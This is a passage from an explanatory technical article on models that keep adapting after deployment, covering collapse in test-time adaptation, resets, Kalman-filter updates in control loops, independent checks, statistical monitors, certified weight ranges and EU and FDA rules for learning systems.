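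### Collapse in long runs

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested the leading methods of the time on streams of 7.5 million images with gradually changing distortions. All but one eventually became less accurate than the unadapted network. On the easiest streams, Tent's accuracy averaged 3.9 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for the unadapted network.

Two simple methods did much better. Recalculating the normalisation statistics for each batch, without training on any predictions, gave 42.6 percent. Training on confident predictions but restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps gave 49.3 percent. Adaptation therefore helped over short periods and did harm when its errors were left to accumulate.

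This makes short tests hard to interpret. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, over 256 batches. When one type of noise returned after 160 batches of other distortions, Tent's accuracy on it had risen from 74.4 to 76.4 percent. But the streams in the 2023 study ran for about 117,000 batches. The problem also occurs with text, where *CTTA-T* (2025) reports accumulating errors in all the existing methods it compared on long sequences of tasks.

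In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) measured how many classes a network was effectively using. For example, the number is 10 if the network's predictions are spread equally over ten classes. In their experiments, the error tended to rise as this number fell.

When the network adapted quickly to a stream where some classes were much more common than others, it collapsed in two of three runs. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same false confidence as in the filter that measured its own predictions. Balancing the classes among recent labels before training on them prevented the collapse and reduced the gap to 0.07.

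Some of these tests used extreme settings. Tent collapsed in all three runs at the learning rate Amar and Lindenbaum call medium speed, but that rate was 320 times the best one. The error of EATA, which trains only on confident and varied predictions, rose from 58.1 to 78.6 percent over five passes. Its learning rate was 30 times the rate at which it had been stable in another test, and Amar and Lindenbaum had switched off the term that keeps its weights near their original values. The results therefore show how a collapse develops, but not how likely it is at ordinary settings.

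A model that predicts only a few classes can also be correct. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared in the stream, EATA with a lower learning rate reduced error from 51.2 to 44.2 percent. Balancing its labels across all 1,000 classes left the error higher, at 48.7 percent. Without true labels, a collapse is hard to distinguish from a real change in the inputs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) warns that such failures often occur silently and proposes a statistical monitor for them.

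### When the original model has also failed

Resets, frozen teachers and penalties for moving away from the original weights all rely on the original model, which can be inaccurate on new data. Without adaptation, ResNet-50, a standard image network, is only 1.3 percent accurate on the hardest of the long streams, compared with 76 percent on clean images.

Even so, the original weights can be a good starting point. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the network only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They start with the layers nearest the output and restore more if the concentration is severe. On the hardest streams, ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing the original weights into the current ones, was 12.5 percent accurate without resets. Resets at fixed intervals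 raised this to 15.4 percent, and the adaptive resets raised it to 22.2 percent. ETA, a version of EATA without the term that anchors its weights, fell to 0.3 percent, below the unadapted network.

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that existing methods pull the weights towards the original model just as strongly when that model is nearly useless. Its method weakens the pull when the original model's predictions are uncertain. On the hardest streams, this reduced the pull to about a quarter of its usual strength.

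The full method lowered ResNet-50's average error across the three levels of difficulty by 1.05 percentage points. But the paper attributes only about 0.04 points of this to weakening the influence of the original model. The rest came from other changes, such as averaging the predictions for an image and its mirror image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a constant pull toward the original model does much harm.

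The method also can't detect an original model that is confidently wrong. One test scrambled the original model's class labels without changing its confidence. The new method's error was then 1.1 points higher than that of ROID with adaptive resets on a vision transformer, another type of image network, but 0.2 points lower on ResNet-50.

The two 2026 studies disagree about whether resets help a vision transformer on the hardest streams. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

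| Method | Lim and colleagues | *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| ROID without resets | 14.3 | 24.0 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 28.1 | 16.0 |

The later paper's explanation is that resets return the model towards a poor original. Yet in its tests, adaptive resets slightly helped ResNet-50, whose original accuracy was far lower. Different run lengths may explain part of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues plot results for up to 110,000 batches, while a complete run in the later paper has 3,128 batches. In a run that short, ROID may not have collapsed yet, so a reset would mostly discard useful adaptation.

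An engineer would face a similar problem after a real change in a plant, such as the higher pressure drop in the cracker. Restoring the original weights would remove any accumulated errors, but the model would no longer fit the plant.

### Adaptation inside a control loop

Suppose a controller uses a model to decide how far to move a valve. Moving the valve by u changes a tank's level by g × u, and the true g is 1. The controller sets u to the distance to the target level divided by its estimate of g. The remaining distance is then (1 − g / estimate) times the previous one. If the estimate is below 0.5, each move overshoots the target by more than the previous distance, and the oscillation grows.

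A Kalman filter now updates the estimate of g after each move. The estimate starts at 1 with a variance of 4, which is large because the valve has hardly moved for a long time. R is 0.1. The level is 0.5 below the target, so the controller moves the valve by 0.5. At the same moment, a brief leak lowers the level by 0.33.

The filter has no term for leaks, so it attributes the shortfall to g. The gain is 4 × 0.5 / (0.5² × 4 + 0.1) = 1.82, and the estimate falls to 1 − 1.82 × 0.33 = 0.4. The level is now 0.33 below the target. The controller moves the valve by 0.33 / 0.4 = 0.83, and the level ends up 0.50 above the target.

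The filter recovers here because the large move reveals a lot about g. The next update raises the estimate to 0.83, and the next move brings the level to within about 0.1 of the target. But if an operator had stopped the updates after the leak, the estimate would have stayed at 0.4 and the distance to the target would have grown by half with every move. Stopping adaptation is therefore safe only if the current model is safe to use. Otherwise, the operator also has to restore a trusted model or switch to another controller.

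A controller that always reacts the same way can also hide errors in the model. Suppose the next deviation from the target is a × deviation + g × u, where u is the valve move, and the controller always sets u to −0.5 × deviation. A plant with a = 1 and g = 1 halves the deviation at every step, and so does one with a = 1.5 and g = 2. If the controller starts reacting twice as strongly, the first plant reaches the target in one step, but the second overshoots by half the deviation. Small test moves of the valve would distinguish the two plants.

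An adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket aircraft, which broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA and Air Force investigators linked the initial loss of control to an electrical disturbance, distraction and a misread instrument. Adams recovered from a spin, but the aircraft's MH-96 control system, which adjusted its own gain (the strength of its control responses), then began to oscillate. The oscillation kept the gain from falling as the aircraft descended into denser air. The MH-96 contained no neural network, so the accident is evidence about adaptive control in general, not about updating network weights with a Kalman filter.

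There is much less evidence about adapting neural networks in control loops. Hammond and colleagues developed SEKF with control and optimisation in mind, but tested only its forecasts. Their simulated diabetic patient had a simple controller that stopped the insulin when blood glucose was low. The controller used the simulated glucose level rather than the network's forecasts, so the network's errors could not affect the patient. They leave the use of SEKF in a control loop, including its stability, to future work.

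They state that an extended Kalman filter should converge exponentially if the initial weights are optimal, the system is smooth enough and the data reveal the model's errors. This claim covers only the convergence of the weights, not the stability of the plant and controller together.

The off-road vehicle that Levy and colleagues tested comes closer, because it used a model that adapted as it drove. The test shows that adaptation in a loop can work, but it was short and the filter adjusted only a few parameters, so it doesn't show that adaptation stays stable over months.

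### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 batches, of which 50 are defective. The model flags 60 batches for laboratory tests, and 30 of those are defective. The laboratory records 30 correct warnings and 30 false alarms, but it never tests the 20 defective batches that the model missed.

Training on these results mainly teaches the model to give fewer warnings. Suppose it then flags only 40 batches, of which 24 are defective. The share of warnings that are false alarms falls from 50 to 40 percent, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed defects rises from 20 to 26.

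A filter should treat an untested batch as a missing measurement. If the software instead records every untested batch as good, the model is supplying its own labels again, and the filter becomes more certain that the defective batches the model missed were good.

Testing some unflagged batches at random would reveal the missed defects, but slowly. With the original 60 warnings, testing 5 percent of the other 940 batches would take 47 extra tests and find one missed defect on average. Finding ten would take about 470 tests. Thompson sampling, which the bandit experiments used to choose uncertain options more often, could direct tests to batches where the model's predictions are uncertain. It would work less well for defects that the model misses with high confidence, so some tests should remain random.

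Training also has to account for how the plant selected batches for testing. If the plant randomly tests 5 percent of unflagged batches, each tested batch represents 20 unflagged ones, so its result should count 20 times as much as a flagged batch's. Dividing R by 20 would give the result that influence in a Kalman filter, but the filter's variance would then fall as if the laboratory had tested 20 separate batches.

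## Independent checks on a model that keeps changing

Testing unflagged batches at random works because the model does not affect which ones are tested. A check on an updated model needs to be similarly independent, using data or criteria that the update did not use. It only protects the plant if someone has the authority to stop the update when the result is bad.

When the cracker's flow sensor was faulty, the network's error fell even though the network was learning false readings. The error was not an independent check, because it was computed from the same readings as the update and was the quantity the update reduces. A laboratory sample of the heavy naphtha would provide separate data, and checking that the products add up to the feed would provide a separate criterion. But neither prevents harm if the person who sees the bad result cannot switch off the updates or restore an older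 model.

Data can also be only partly independent. A Kalman filter predicts each reading before learning from it, so the prediction error, called the innovation, tests the model on new data. This test can reveal that an earlier update fitted random noise, but not that all the readings share a calibration error.

A second model is a weak check if it has learned from the same readings as the first. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in learned simulators that engineers use to evaluate other systems. If the simulator and the system share data or internal features, both can fail in the same way at the same time.

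### Why the filter's covariance is not a check

The covariance P may look like a built-in check, since it is supposed to measure how uncertain the weights are. For the single number b, one full cycle of the filter changes it as follows:

next P = (P + Q) × R / (P + Q + R)

The formula contains no observed output, so an engineer could calculate the variance before the first measurement arrives. With Q = 0.2 and R = 1, a variance of 0.8 becomes 0.5, then 0.41, then 0.38, even if the meter is connected to the wrong pipe.

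For a linear model with many weights, the formula also contains H, which depends only on the inputs. P therefore measures how tightly the inputs have constrained each combination of weights, if Q and R are right. It doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate.

In an extended Kalman filter, earlier outputs also affect P, but only by moving the point at which the filter linearises the network. This can make P more misleading. The table continues the two-weight network example, where the first reading at x = 1 was either 1.2 or a false 12, and adds a second reading at x = 1.

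| First reading | Weights after the first reading | Variance of w1 after the second | Variance of w2 after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.618 and 2.035 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| 12 (false) | 5.22 and 3.39 | 0.031 | 0.049 |

The false reading leaves the variance of w2 at about half of what it would otherwise be, because it moves w1 to 5.22. At that value tanh is almost exactly 1, so the output is practically equal to w2 and the second reading seems to measure w2 directly.

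The weighted filter and Titsias and colleagues' learned forgetting rate do let surprising readings affect the covariance P directly. But both use the same readings that update the weights, so neither provides a check based on independent data. A slowly drifting sensor also produces few surprising readings for them to respond to.

### What common checks miss

A protected reference set is a collection of labelled examples that no update trains on. Running each updated model on it can show that the model has lost an old skill, such as forecasting at a feed rate the plant has not used for months. An overall average can hide such a loss, so each important condition needs its own score. If only 5 of 1,000 examples come from plant start-ups, a classifier that now misclassifies all of them loses at most half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

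Reusing a reference set also makes it a weaker check. If 20 harmful updates each have a 5 percent chance of passing, on average one will pass. An engineer who keeps changing the filter's settings until an update passes is in effect training on the reference set.

Another check runs the updated model in parallel with the released one and records its predictions without acting on them. This tests the update on current data but doesn't show what would happen if the updated model were in control. In the tank controller example, the true effect g of a valve move is 1, and a bad update has lowered the estimate to 0.4. If the released model moves the valve by 0.1 each time, the bad model's predictions are off by 0.06, while the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.32. It would take about 440 moves for the bad model's extra squared error to stand out at two standard deviations. If the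 bad model controlled the valve, each move would increase the distance to the target by half.

The ride-hailing company Lyft dealt with this gap by alternating between policies in live operation. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes how Lyft used these experiments to validate a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with riders, before introducing it worldwide. Such tests reveal the real consequences of an update, but they expose users to any harm it causes.

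Limits on weight change keep a model close to a tested version, but equal changes in the weights can have very different effects. In the two-weight network, a small change in w1 affects the output about six times as much at x = 1 as at x = 4.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, report an extreme case. They update language models that store each weight in 4 bits, so each stored value stands for a small range of possible weights. Training may move a weight only within its range, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. One update went badly wrong, and even after they moved every weight back inside its range, the model was useless, with a perplexity of about 2.1 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, and for a usable model it is typically in the tens at most.

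Saved versions allow a rollback if someone finds a fault. For a Kalman filter, each version must include both the weights and P, because old weights combined with a newer, smaller P would adapt too slowly. The versions must also go back far enough. Suppose a sensor's bias grows by 0.01 units per step and an engineer discovers it at step 1,000. If the system saves a version every 100 steps and keeps the last five, the oldest dates from step 600 and has already absorbed about 5.9 units of the bias. Rolling back also doesn't undo what operators did based on the bad forecasts.

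### A statistical alarm for adapting models

All these checks raise the question of how much error should trigger an alarm. Testing after every batch makes this harder, because a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will almost certainly raise a false alarm at some point if someone repeats it on hundreds of separate batches. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues proposed for test-time adaptation is designed for repeated testing. It raises an alarm at step t if

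L > U + tolerance

L is a lower bound on the average error since deployment, with each batch's error measured for the model version that classified it. U is an upper bound on the original model's error on the original kind of data. The tolerance was 5 percentage points in most tests. L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 17.5 percent chance that L fails at some step and a 2.5 percent chance that U fails, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20 percent.

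Calculating L this way requires true labels, which test-time adaptation lacks. The monitor replaces them with the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class:

1. Before deployment, the engineer sets aside labelled examples of the original data (1,000 in these tests) and finds the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones.
2. After each adaptation step, the monitor runs the updated model on the same examples and chooses a new threshold.
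3. It then flags every new input whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

The second step is needed because some methods change how uncertain the model is. Tent, for example, trains the model to be more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs.

The share of wrong predictions equals the share of flagged inputs, minus those flagged but right, plus those wrong but not flagged. Only the first of these is visible without labels. The monitor uses the original data to estimate the second and leaves out the third, which can only make the estimate lower. Suppose it flagged 15 percent of the original examples, a third of which the model had classified correctly. If it now flags 40 percent of new inputs, it concludes that at least 40 − 5 = 35 percent of the predictions are wrong. (The monitor then lowers this figure further to allow for sampling error.)

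This conclusion assumes that the share of all inputs that the monitor flags but the model gets right has risen from its original value, on average, by no more than the share that are unflagged errors. If the model were right on half of the flagged inputs and only 3 percent of all inputs were unflagged errors, the true error would be 23 percent and the bound of 35 percent would be wrong.

Overconfidence causes the opposite problem. If 60 percent of the predictions are wrong but the monitor flags only 10 percent of the inputs, the bound is 5 percent and the monitor raises no alarm. The assumption still holds in this case, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

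Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on image streams. On photographs with the most severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all four. It also detected a real rise in error on a stream of yearbook portraits. It did not go off on unaltered photographs or on satellite images, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When the noise increased gradually, the monitor's bound stayed close to the one calculated from true labels. Using the average uncertainty as the error rate failed to detect the rise in all but one case.

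They also gave Tent a very high learning rate, which made it collapse until it assigned every image to the same class. The alarm went off soon afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own probabilities. Because the collapse was sudden, the result is weaker evidence of how the alarm would perform on models that deteriorate over many thousands of batches.

The alarm failed for two methods that adapt only the last layer, because they made the uncertainty too similar across inputs. It improved when Schirmer and colleagues measured how far each image's features were from those typical of the nearest class. To discover such a problem, an engineer would need labelled data from the changed conditions, which are missing.

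Because L tracks the average since deployment, a long period of good performance also delays the alarm. Suppose a model's error is 10 percent for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 50 percent. Even if every error were known exactly, the average would take about 1,400 more batches to pass 15 percent. Restarting the monitor periodically would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

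The monitor is only partly independent of the adaptation. The adaptation does not use the labelled examples, but the uncertainty that the monitor measures is close to the quantity that Tent reduces. A plant with occasional laboratory results could instead use the labelled version of the monitor, which does not need the assumption about flagged inputs. The stated false-alarm rate would still not apply directly, because the method assumes that observations are independent, while consecutive readings from a plant usually resemble each other.

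### A certified range of weights

An alarm reacts only after errors have accumulated. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead calculates in advance how far each weight can move without making a specified behaviour unsafe. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take.

The engineer first lists every state in which some action is dangerous, along with the safe actions in that state. In a grid world with holes in the ice, for example, stepping towards an adjacent hole is dangerous. The method then searches for the largest box of weight settings around the original network in which the network always picks a safe action. To check a box, it passes the range of each weight through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the score of every action.

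A network that picks its most probable action can pick a dangerous one even when the safe actions have most of the probability. This happens, for example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and a dangerous one has 0.39. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M / (M + 1), where M is the number of safe actions. With two safe actions, the total must exceed two thirds, so at least one of them has more than a third and the dangerous actions together have less than a third. The most probable action is then safe.

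During later training, the method moves any weight that leaves the box back to its edge. The guarantee therefore holds after every update, whatever the new data contain. It requires four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every dangerous state has at least one safe action.
- The original network meets the probability requirement.
- The network always takes its most probable action.

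Anisimov and colleagues trained networks on one small grid, then adapted them to a second grid with the hazards in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task. The first two results columns show safety on the original grid, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

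| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe journeys | Reward on the new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned apples | Fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned apples | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned apples | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

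In the frozen lake task, a few wrong actions made most journeys unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning. In the apple task, the networks never reached the states where they would have taken wrong actions, so a test that only counted accidents would have missed the problem.

The certificate covers only the hazards on the original list. If a hole opens in a new place, the box does not stop the network from walking into it. The box may also contain no good solution to the new task, and on a larger lake SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than unrestricted training. In a plant, nobody can list every state, because temperatures and flows vary continuously. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

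In principle, the box could also limit a Kalman filter, since the guarantee depends only on the resulting weights. But the filter would still reduce P as if it had made the full correction, so P would understate the uncertainty in any weight held at the edge of the box.

### Whether updates should wait for a check

The strictest policy would require every update to pass an independent check before it affects the plant. The main argument for this is that changing the weights produces a different model from the one that was tested. Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of updating a deployed language model is the loss of its certification rather than the computing time, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe, either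 because users feed it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. Testing before release would then provide less protection.

Being able to restore the certified file does not solve this, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the original validation applies to the updated model. In one of their tests, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by 8.2 points after a single update, even though rounding still recovered the released file.

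Some earlier validation can still hold after the weights change. SafeAdapt's certificate, for example, remains valid for every setting of the weights in its box, though only for one property. Whether a test result carries over depends on whether the test covered a range of weights or just one setting.

The most obvious objection to the strict policy is delay. If b rises by d at every step and a check takes D steps, waiting adds d × D to the error. With d = 0.1 and a check lasting 60 steps, waiting adds 6 units, whereas a filter with a well-chosen gain trails by about 0.3. The off-road vehicle updated its model five times a second, so a 20-second check would hold up 100 updates, and the vehicle might have reached different ground by then.

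A check can also reject a correct update because its reference data are out of date. If b has risen by 3, the correct model has an error of 3 on reference data from before the rise, while the outdated model has an error of zero. Fresh laboratory samples would avoid this but take time to collect. Old data are still useful for testing relationships that drift should not change, such as whether opening a valve raises the flow.

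The third objection is that a frozen model can do harm too. Behdin and colleagues reject the view that a thoroughly tested, fixed policy is safer than one that keeps learning. They write, "Fixed policies either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, the fixed policy eventually failed, while one that kept learning continued to work. The cracker example supports their point, since its unadapted network became useless after the pressure drop increased.

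The commercial examples provide less evidence about safety. Lyft reported more than 30 million dollars in extra annual revenue and shorter waits for riders. Cursor, whose tool suggests code to programmers, releases newly trained versions every 1.5 to 2 hours. It reported a 28 percent higher acceptance rate with 21 percent fewer suggestions. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (1.28 × 0.79 = 1.01), and the gain was mainly fewer unwanted ones. Neither company's figures measure how often an update caused harm. An interval of an hour or more between updates also leaves time for an automatic check.

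Behdin and colleagues also limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, and they acknowledge that a deteriorating sensor could corrupt what a system learns. An independent check serves largely to find out whether the signal is still trustworthy. Although their argument shows that a model may have to change, they do not defend unchecked adaptation. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate.

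*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, treats online adaptation as a change that calls for an analysis of its effects, a traceable version and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It calls for repeating only the tests that a change could affect, rather than complete recertification after every observation.

One way to apply this is to let updates take effect immediately until the model's total change reaches a limit, like the one against manipulated data, and then require a check before the model changes further. The limit must be at least as large as the real drift between two checks. If b can plausibly drift by 0.01 per step and checks occur every 100 steps, the limit must be at least 1, which also lets false data move b by 1 before anyone notices. With a check every 1,000 steps, both figures rise to 10, so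 more frequent checks allow a tighter limit. In a neural network, it is better to limit the change in predictions on a fixed set of inputs than the change in weights, and this requires no labels.

This arrangement works if any change within the limit is tolerable. If a single update can make a controller unstable, as in the tank example, it should be checked before it is applied.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

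Regulators in the United States and the European Union also let a company get approval in advance for changes it has described, so not every update needs a new approval.

For medical devices in the United States, the description is called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews it with the device application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

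The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their use. These systems must pass a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification triggers a new one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

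Under Article 15(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A network that only forecasts a refinery's product flows would probably not count as high-risk.

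When a Kalman filter makes the updates, deciding what counts as a change determined in advance is harder. The provider can specify the equations, Q, R and the starting covariance exactly, but the resulting weights depend on measurements that do not exist yet. Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", so describing the equations alone may not be enough. The provider could also specify limits on how far the predictions may move, the tests that each version must pass and the conditions for a rollback. An assessor could evaluate those in advance without knowing the future weights.
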